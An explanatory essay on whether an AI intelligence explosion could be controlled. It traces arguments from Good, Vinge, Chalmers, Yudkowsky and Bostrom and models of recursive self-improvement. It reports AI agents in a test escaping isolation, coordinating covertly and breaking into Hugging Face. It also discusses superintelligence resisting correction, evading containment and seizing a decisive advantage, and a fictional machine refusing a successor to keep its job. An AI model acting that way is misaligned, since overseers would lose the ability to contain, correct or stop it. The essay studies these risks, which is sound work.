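# Can an Intelligence Explosion Be Controlled?

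## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would it mean to control one?

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that AI systems themselves cause by doing AI research. The phrase goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity (Good, 1966). Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

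*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. (The co-authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.) At ten times today's pace, for example, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. The fast but fairly steady progress of the last few years does not meet this definition.

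An intelligence explosion could arise from a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research join the research workforce and help build better systems, which add to that workforce again. Older technologies have also helped improve themselves (better chips run better software for designing chips), but people still did much of the work in every round. As machines take over more of that work, each improvement speeds up a larger part of the next round.

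Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers. Even if that is ten times too high, two million would remain, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than present ones, and nobody has built such systems yet.

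The loop in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves or build better successors is called recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly. He includes systems that edit their own files or build entirely new systems, whether people still do most of the work or machines do it alone, and whether the gains explode or quickly fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is therefore only one possible outcome of recursive self-improvement. In Ord's broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

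Much depends on how long it takes to get from one system to its better successor, which Ord calls the generation time. Developers can use better software in their research almost at once, but better chips take years of construction and manufacturing, so much of the current discussion concerns explosions driven by software improvements alone.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

Many writers call the same event "the singularity", and the word causes trouble, because futurists and mathematicians mean different things by it.

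The futurists' sense of "singularity" comes from a memoir. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with his late friend about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. They were discussing technology in general, and the passage doesn't mention thinking machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the link with machines to prominence. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, used the name for the arrival of intelligence greater than ours, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The singularity in this sense is primarily a limit on prediction. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel an opaque wall across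 the future, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable. He also listed routes to the singularity that need no self-improving AI, such as biological enhancement of the human brain.

In mathematics, the relevant kind of singularity occurs when a quantity grows without bound within a finite time. Suppose a quantity doubles in 12 months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The total time, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, never exceeds 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit inside two years. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line called an asymptote. Exponential growth, where every doubling takes equally long, can become very steep but stays finite at every date.

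One well-known curve of this kind dates from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to estimates of world population over some two thousand years and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster wanted to draw attention to population growth and, as Time reported, did not really expect an infinite number of people. The equation fitted well for decades. Around 1993, the world's population began to fall behind it, partly because birth rates were declining, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall finds no fault with the mathematics but argues that the mistake was to treat a passing demographic change as a timeless law.

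Models of AI progress can have the same shape, and modelers are just as cautious about taking them literally. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Modelers expect the equation to stop fitting before the date at which it reaches infinity, possibly after capability has grown by many orders of magnitude.

Either meaning can therefore apply without the other. Growth could stay finite and still leave people unable to foresee or direct what follows. A quantity can also go to infinity without much happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between mistakes on some kind of task, which becomes infinite when the system stops making those mistakes, even though its reliability has only reached 100%. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) knowingly added to the confusion by choosing a middle course, using "singularity" for Good's recursive explosion itself,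 whether or not anything goes to infinity. "Intelligence explosion" is the less ambiguous name for that process.

### Control of what?

In this debate, control means people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems and the process that produces them. It has three parts, containment, alignment and pacing, which need different tools and can fail separately.

Containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever its goals. The simplest example is an "air-gapped" computer, which has no connection to outside networks. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring such isolation for some tests and uses of automated AI researchers. Containment doesn't require anyone to understand the system's goals, but it works only if the barrier holds. In July 2026 a barrier failed at OpenAI, which was running roughly 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests in isolation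 from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Alignment means making a system's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that the important thing with machines that design better machines would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". A fully aligned system would need no barrier. But a developer who relies on alignment alone has no fallback if the goals turn out to be slightly wrong. Another difficulty is that a system's makers and humanity may want different things.

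Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability grows, up to a full stop. The limits apply to developers, investors and governments. Ord mentions speed limits on the monthly increase in capability, enforced pauses when systems reach certain levels, and bans on particular approaches to self-improvement. Chan and colleagues would add tools for verifying that parties to an agreement keep to it, and procedures, prepared with data centre operators, for halting specific research workloads. Pacing gives people more time to try to make AI systems safe, but it doesn't itself make any given system safe.

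Controlling an AI system is different from controlling the pace of AI development, and a case from Vinge shows how the first can succeed while the second fails. Suppose a company builds in rules strict enough to make its system safe, but they also make it clearly less able than a version without them. Vinge expected human competition to favour the unrestricted version, so a rival builds that one and development continues no more slowly than before, even though the company's own system behaves well. The reverse is also possible, since every developer might honour a pause on new systems in the same week that an existing one gets out of its test environment.

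### How strong is "cannot"?

The claim "it cannot be controlled" also varies in strength. It may mean that control is impossible in principle, infeasible in the time available, or unlikely given how people behave. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not support the others.

If control is impossible in principle, no developer can achieve it, however careful or patient. Only a general argument could establish this, such as a theorem about what one program can determine about another. No number of escapes from test environments would be enough, because the next design might contain the system. A single method that worked would refute the claim that control is impossible, but it is hard to know that a method has worked when the system is much cleverer than the people testing it.

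Control is infeasible if capability grows faster than people can devise the means of control and put them in place. Relevant measurements include generation times, rates of progress in AI research and in alignment, and the number of years legislators spend on a law. Many of Chan and colleagues' concerns are about speed. They note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and administer it to one recipient after another. In cybersecurity, attack and defence might keep pace because both are largely digital. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance, because progress during an explosion would outrun normal policymaking. A claim that control is infeasible always depends on a rate and a starting date, so it can become false if people slow the process down or start preparing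 sooner.

The claim that control is unlikely is a forecast about human conduct. Even if the technical means exist or could exist, companies and states may be unwilling to accept the disadvantages of restraint while others press on. The relevant evidence is the study of incentives, the history of agreements about other dangerous technologies, and the record of what AI developers and governments have done when caution was against their interests. Vinge made this kind of forecast when he wrote that laws against such machines merely assure that someone else will get them first. Yet in the next paragraph he calls confinement "intrinsically impractical", which is much closer to a claim of impossibility and would need a different defence.

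These three views also support different policies. Someone who believes that control is impossible in principle has reason to want such systems never built. Someone who thinks it is infeasible at the present pace might see great value in a five-year delay, and someone who thinks it is merely unlikely will look to treaties, liability and inspection. Each view can also be about containment, alignment or pacing, so the one short sentence covers nine possible claims. For instance, a proof that nobody can verify a machine's goals would not settle whether governments can agree to stop building the machine.

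### The two claims

Two claims are at issue. The first is that an intelligence explosion is by nature uncontrollable. "By nature" suggests that control is impossible in principle, although Vinge also based his argument on competition, as his remark about laws shows. The second is that most civilisations that start an intelligence explosion do not survive it.

The claim about survival does not follow from the claim about control. An uncontrolled explosion need not be fatal. In 1959 Good thought an explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Control would not guarantee survival either. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that the prospect could give its rivals a reason to strike first. This could happen even if every machine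 did exactly what its owners wanted. The claim about survival is also about how often civilisations survive an intelligence explosion, and we know of only one civilisation, which has not yet had one.

This claim appears in fiction as well as in essays, and the two have never been clearly separate on this subject. Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point about ultraintelligent machines outside science fiction. Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, recalls that the ideas took many decades to move from science fiction to popular science magazines and then to serious philosophers. A novelist can invent the number of civilisations that failed, but an essayist who writes that ninety-nine in a hundred fail is making an estimate and needs evidence for it. Essayists may also connect the claim with the absence of visible alien civilisations and suggest that the intelligence explosion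 could be the Great Filter, meaning whatever makes it rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space.

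## How did the argument that it cannot be controlled develop?

The earliest form of the argument left a good deal of room for control. Good lectured at an IBM research laboratory in December 1958, and the company printed a report based on the lecture the following year. His main subject was the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a machine that would learn to tell patterns apart without anyone specifying the differences. The remark about utopia and extermination comes from this report. Good expected that once machines could design better machines, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to them and no longer have to work. People would exert their influence before then, through the aim they gave the machines.

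The same report offers a reason to think that giving a machine an aim might be hard. Good thought that engineers might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. He also thought it could help to leave some of a machine's wiring to chance, because randomness might solve some design problems by avoiding them. An engineer who avoids a problem this way could build a working machine without knowing how to give it a particular aim.

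### The docile machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) later inspired the argument that an intelligence explosion cannot be controlled, yet it opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good thought that once a machine could design machines better than people could, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. After the first ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, people would never have to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

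Good's proviso implies that people may not know how to control the machine and will have to ask it. This is nearly circular, since the machine's advice is useful only if the machine is already trustworthy, though a first machine that is docile for the time being could help people control its successors. But Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

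Good was also unsure whether the machine would be a benefit. He suggested valuing it at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world had been estimated at £100 billion or more. His reason was that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but he added that its value could be negative, since the human race might instead become redundant. He also considered an obstacle to the explosion from a science-fiction story, in which a machine refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

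Later in life, Good apparently turned against his opening sentence. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he submitted a biography at its request, written in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat says that Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him a copy after Good's death. Barrat quotes from it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. In the quoted lines, Good attributes the sentence to the Cold War and "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He says that people cannot prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and he calls people lemmings.

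Barrat reports both the reversal and the reason for it in Good's own words, but they amount to a few sentences in an unpublished document, and "suspects" is a cautious word. Good does not explain why states could not agree to stop. He withdraws nothing about the explosion itself, but the sign of the machine's value in megakeynes has changed, and so has his hope that people would be in a position to ask for instructions.

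Barrat complains that writers almost always leave out both the opening sentence and the proviso. Two of the best-known later papers, one by Chalmers and one by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quote Good's famous passage but stop just before the proviso. Vinge quoted the proviso in full and then rejected it.

### Competition

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but not its most disturbing consequences. He argued that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person as one. On this view, control cannot depend on the machine's docility and would have to come from something else, if it is possible at all.

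Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against the idea that machines could think. Some participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed. If those participants were right, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it, and the runaway would never start.

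But he was sure that if the singularity could happen, it would. He argued that even if governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it, progress would continue, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage that is "economic, military, even artistic". Good later summarized this argument as "international competition".

Vinge's argument is stronger for small steps than for the last one. A company or an army gains from a slightly better machine whatever its rivals do, but a government would gain nothing by being first to build a machine that it expected to destroy everyone, itself included. The argument therefore works best if nobody can tell which step is the dangerous one. Vinge did expect the decisive event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers, whom he imagined protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

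Vinge argued that people cannot prevent the singularity but can set its initial conditions. "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things", he wrote, though he added that it may not be clear what the right nudge is. The approach he explored at most length was intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more capable instead of building a separate mind. His examples included chess tournaments for teams of a human and a computer, and decision software in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.

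He favoured this route for two reasons. He thought it was probably much easier than building an artificial mind, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. It would also let people take part in what followed, and the best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors. The ease matters because, by his argument, competition would defeat any precaution that slows a developer down, but it would give developers a reason to take a safer route that is also quicker.

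Vinge had hoped to find clearly safer approaches in amplifying human intelligence, but he admitted that he had not. He thought that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that humans had evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, whereas a mind built from scratch might be more benign. He suggested that people recognise something as profound as AI in work on networks and interfaces, but not that they neglect AI research.

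### Superintelligence, absent defeaters

Good's inference took up a few lines, and a reader who doubted it had little to get hold of. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt it so that opponents would have to say which step they rejected. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows:

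1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So, before too long, there will be AI++.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't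 produce more intelligent children. A learning algorithm is extendible, because researchers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

The third premise is Good's, and it depends on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each system can build one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks the thesis has some plausibility because small differences in ability among human designers lead to large differences in what they design.

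Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require a single thing called intelligence. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as skill at programming, and that increases along with other capacities people care about. He says it is a substantive open question how far they increase together. The answer matters a great deal for control, because if programming ability exploded while the ability to deceive people or wage war lagged behind, software would improve enormously but perhaps little else would change. He replies that a system with great design ability could probably build other systems that have the missing skills.

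The defeaters are either situational or motivational. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters, which Chalmers thinks are the most likely, are an unwillingness to continue or a desire to stop others from continuing. People might decline to build AI+, or forbid it, and AI+ systems might decline to build their successors because they see that it is not in their interests. When Chalmers discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government would not try it. They reasoned, as Vinge had, that prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Their response shows that the people who would have to carry out such a policy find the argument natural, but it cannot show what a government would do.

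Chalmers's conclusion is weaker than it may look. "Soon after" means within decades, so all four lines could be true even if years of progress are never compressed into months. He thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. The conclusion is also only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it, which might be human restraint. It contains nothing about control.

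Chalmers discusses control only when he turns to how people might influence the outcome. He calls a "leakproof" singularity, in which superintelligent systems stay inside a simulated world, an unattainable ideal. He also thinks that giving the first systems good values would not guarantee that those values last until AI++. In a crisis, for example, a well-meaning system might have to create a powerful successor at once, without time to get the successor's values quite right. Even a system that was not hostile could be dangerous. If it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run.

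### From speed to dominance

Chalmers had left open how strongly improvements feed into further improvements. Yudkowsky (2013) made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He called this "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a system gains by using its mental work to make its mind larger, faster or better designed.

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Such a reaction grows if k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron eventually gives rise to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. In Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite, k reached 1.0006 and output doubled every two minutes, until his team shut it down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late.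 If the other neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Nobody could have found that out safely by adding bricks and watching the instruments. Fermi was safe because he understood neutrons beforehand, and Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands the workings of minds nearly so well.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. With k below 1, attempts at self-improvement fizzle out. With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, which causes unprecedented disruption but leaves people some chance to react. With k far above 1, a system can improve quickly because it can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal more computing power, instead of waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky argues for the third possibility, while asking for formal models that historical evidence could refute. Thorstad (2022), in *Against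 the singularity hypothesis*, considers the growth assumptions behind this line of thought scientifically implausible.

Yudkowsky uses the uranium only as a simple example and warns against arguing by analogy from it. Fermi could push a neutron-absorbing rod into the pile, and the bricks would not push it back out, but a system that pursues goals may treat a control as an obstacle and look for a way around it. Yudkowsky thinks a rapid takeoff could turn out well or badly, depending on the system's goals.

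Speed by itself does not give anyone power over others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the two through the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Brundage (2015) found the book markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.

Whether anyone gets such an advantage depends on how long the explosion lasts compared with the gap between competitors. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next. If the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence takes a week, the leader finishes long before the second project begins, and may be able to stop it from ever finishing. If the step takes ten years, several projects go through it together and can keep one another in check. Bostrom thought a fast or moderately fast transition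 was more likely than a slow one.

The advantage could go to a government or company whose system does exactly what it is told, in which case only a few people would keep control. It could also go to a system that nobody controls. Bostrom concluded that this mistake would be permanent, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent people from replacing it or changing its goals. Good and Vinge had both written about humanity falling behind, but neither had explained how one project's error could become permanent for everyone.

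Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, a colleague at the same institute. The book limits the claim in its title to superintelligence built with something like present techniques and understanding. Developers today grow AI systems more than they design them, adjusting billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in other circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly have goals that leave no place for people, and that humanity would get only one attempt. Their argument applies whether or not superintelligence arrives through an intelligence explosion. They think the race to build it can be stopped, and they wrote the book to persuade governments to do so by treaty.

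### One argument from five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole case in one place. Put together, their contributions make an argument with five premises, the uncontrollability argument:

1. Runaway growth: self-improvement accelerates far beyond the human pace.
2. No second chance: people cannot recover from a serious mistake.
3. No containment: nobody can hold or check a superior intellect from outside.
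4. Unreliable goals: nobody can set the system's goals reliably and keep them intact through its successors.
5. No stopping the race: rivals will not hold back.

The argument's conclusion is that people cannot keep control of an intelligence explosion. The writers differ a good deal in how much of the argument they accept.

| Premise | Who asserts it or argues for it | Who doubts it, limits it or does without it |
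|---|---|---|
| Runaway growth | Good in 1965, Vinge, Chalmers, Yudkowsky, Bostrom | Thorstad rejects it; Yudkowsky and Soares do not need it |
| No second chance | Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares | Yudkowsky in 2013 considers a slower course that leaves time to react |
| No containment | Vinge, Bostrom for the long run, Yudkowsky and Soares | Chalmers accepts it for superintelligence but sees better prospects with earlier systems |
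| Unreliable goals | Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares; Chalmers in part | Good in 1959 hoped to give machines the right aim |
| No stopping the race | Vinge; Good in 1998, according to Barrat | Chalmers thinks human reluctance or prevention might stop it; Yudkowsky and Soares call for a treaty |

Vinge's argument depends on the fifth premise more than the table suggests. He objected to built-in safety rules on the grounds that rivals would build the more capable version without them, and this objection would lose most of its force if the rivals could agree on restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, could give up the fifth premise and still believe that anyone who builds a superintelligence by present methods will lose control of it.

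If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows fairly directly. The third, fourth and fifth rule out containment, alignment and pacing, which are the three parts of control. The first two remove the time to notice a failure and the chance to repair it. The five premises together do not imply extinction, because an AI's goals might still turn out well by luck even if nobody can set them reliably.

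The premises are at best probable, though, and they are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If each of the five has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 59%. At 80% each it drops to 33%, and at 70% to 17%. They are unlikely to be independent, since a faster explosion would also make mistakes harder to undo and barriers harder to maintain. However they are related, the chance that all five are true is between 50% and 90% if each is 90% likely. If each is 80% likely, the range is zero to 80%, so the argument could establish almost nothing or quite a lot, depending on that relationship.

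These figures measure how far the argument supports its conclusion, which could be true for another reason. Even if self-improvement turned out to be slow, people might still lose control by handing one decision after another to machines over several decades. Refuting the first premise would therefore defeat this argument without showing that people can stay in control.

People could keep control if just one of the last three premises were false, but it would have to be false in every case. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of giving their system the right goals. The probability that all ten succeed is only about 60%. The second premise determines how serious a failure would be. People might be able to investigate the mistake and recover from it, but if a single failure gave one system a decisive advantage, everyone could lose control.

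The premises also differ in kind. The third, in its strongest form, is a claim about what is possible in principle, while the fifth is a forecast of what companies and governments will do. An argument that needs both can show at most that people will not in fact keep control. Vinge called the singularity an inevitable consequence of "humans' natural competitiveness" and the possibilities inherent in technology, so if an explosion is uncontrollable by nature on his account, human nature is much of the reason.

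## Would self-improvement run away?

The first premise of the uncontrollability argument is that self-improvement accelerates far beyond the human pace. This could be true even if growth stayed finite and soon stopped accelerating. If AI systems made AI research ten times faster and it then stayed at that speed, developers would make a decade of progress every year, which Ord thinks would already introduce many of the dangers. The premise is false if progress continues at roughly today's pace or slows down after AI systems take over the research.

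Whether self-improvement would run away depends largely on diminishing returns, the obstacle that Chalmers took most seriously. Economists have measured how quickly research gets harder in several industries, and many recent models of an intelligence explosion use their equation.

### Efficiency that feeds back on itself

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995. When modelers apply it to AI, A stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work of a given quality a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. The growth rate of A is then:

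growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, so Jones assumed that doubling their number at best doubles their output, which means λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a developer needs four times as many researchers to double the growth rate. The exponent β (beta) describes fishing out, which means that ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. If β is 0.5, quadrupling A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

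With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows for any β above zero. Yet technology has grown exponentially. Jones argued that this was because technology let the population grow exponentially too, which supplied ever more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same data centre run twice as many automated researchers. Replacing L with C × A gives:

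growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Suppose the developer adds no chips, so C stays the same. Progress then accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Each time efficiency (A) doubles, the workforce doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but the remaining ideas get harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 23%, and the next doubling comes sooner. If the values are swapped, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 19%, and progress slows even though the automated workforce keeps growing.

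Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. When Good treated the explosion as beyond question, he was in effect assuming that λ exceeds β.

Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues define it as λ/β and call it the returns to research effort. Both versions are above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. Their values can still differ widely. When λ is 1 and β is 0.2, Ord's r is 1.8 and Chan and colleagues' r is 5. From here on, r means the ratio λ/β.

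Although the model is a theory of intelligence explosions, nothing in it has to become more intelligent. It describes a growing number of researchers who are as good as human ones. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the same workforce could also try to make itself smarter. Chan and colleagues similarly note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They also apply the equation to improvements that make systems more capable, but to do so they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

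### How large is r?

In principle, r is easy to calculate when growth is steady, because additional research effort then exactly makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find. If efficiency doubles twice in the time research effort takes to double once, r is 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this comparison for AI, using the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. It concludes that the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

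Chan and colleagues use estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill drew from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. But the 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast progress would accelerate if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. Their average across the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements alone have recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so the following doublings would take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. If the series went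 on, infinitely many further doublings would fit into the next two months. Chan and colleagues do not expect the series to continue that far, because some problems have to be solved one after another and hardware can only run so fast.

The value of λ is a reason for caution about the 17 months. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6, whereas Jones assumed that it could at most double. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from something else, which would inflate λ. If λ were 1 and r were unchanged, β would be about 0.72, and the tenfold pace would take roughly 23 months. That is still very fast, so the main uncertainty is whether r is above 1.

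Estimates of r have several known problems. The historical estimates come from years in which computing power was growing rapidly, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. Attributing such gains to research alone makes r too high for a future in which computing power stays fixed. But most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as further training on particular skills or better tools for the model to use, and including these could raise r.

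Ho and Whitfill count researchers as the people who have published papers in a field, so their counts could be too low or too high. If the boundary of the field is too narrow, the count misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also drive progress, and if it is too wide, the count includes people who contributed nothing. This does no harm if the numbers inside and outside the boundary grow at the same rate, but they may not.

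### What could hold the loop back

The 17 months also depend on having enough computing power for experiments. AI researchers usually test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experimental work took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. If a developer's automated workforce grew a hundredfold without new chips, each researcher would have a hundredth as much computing power for experiments.

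Whether this stops the loop depends on how large the experiments have to be. If small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, researchers can rely on those, and better software reduces the computing power each one needs. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, better software doesn't help, because it also lets developers train larger models on the same chips, and the experiments have to grow with them. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion would then be impossible. They add that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might learn to do it better. Existing evidence doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, and the answer could decide whether the premise holds while computing power stays fixed.

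A shortage of data may be a smaller obstacle to AI research than to other work. Text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round the shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. Many tasks in AI research also allow quick checks. For example, a system can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. In biology, a check may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

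The loop could run in AI research while other abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so software could become much more efficient while the systems gained little skill at, say, running a company. Chalmers had left open how far different abilities would increase together, and in this model some could improve much faster than others. The argument that an intelligence explosion would be uncontrollable needs more than narrow acceleration, because a system that excels only at speeding up training runs could not overpower a government. But such a system would still be a very good tool for building a broader one, and skill in programming carries over to computer security.

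Within AI research, too, some tasks will be harder to automate than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need almost no computing power, the other would need as much as before, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI systems learn to improve the other process as well. Spurts can also end because a task has a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, better code can be at most twice as fast.

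Similar arithmetic applies to researchers' time. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed and machines did the rest instantly, research could go up to ten times faster, but its speed could not grow without limit. The maximum speedup would be larger if people had to do less of the work, and only twofold if they had to do half.

The speed at which AI systems take over the remaining tasks therefore matters, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a model of the wider economy. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, which then run more software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback are together strong enough to overcome diminishing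 returns. So even if the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, it could still lead to an explosion when combined with feedback from the rest of the economy.

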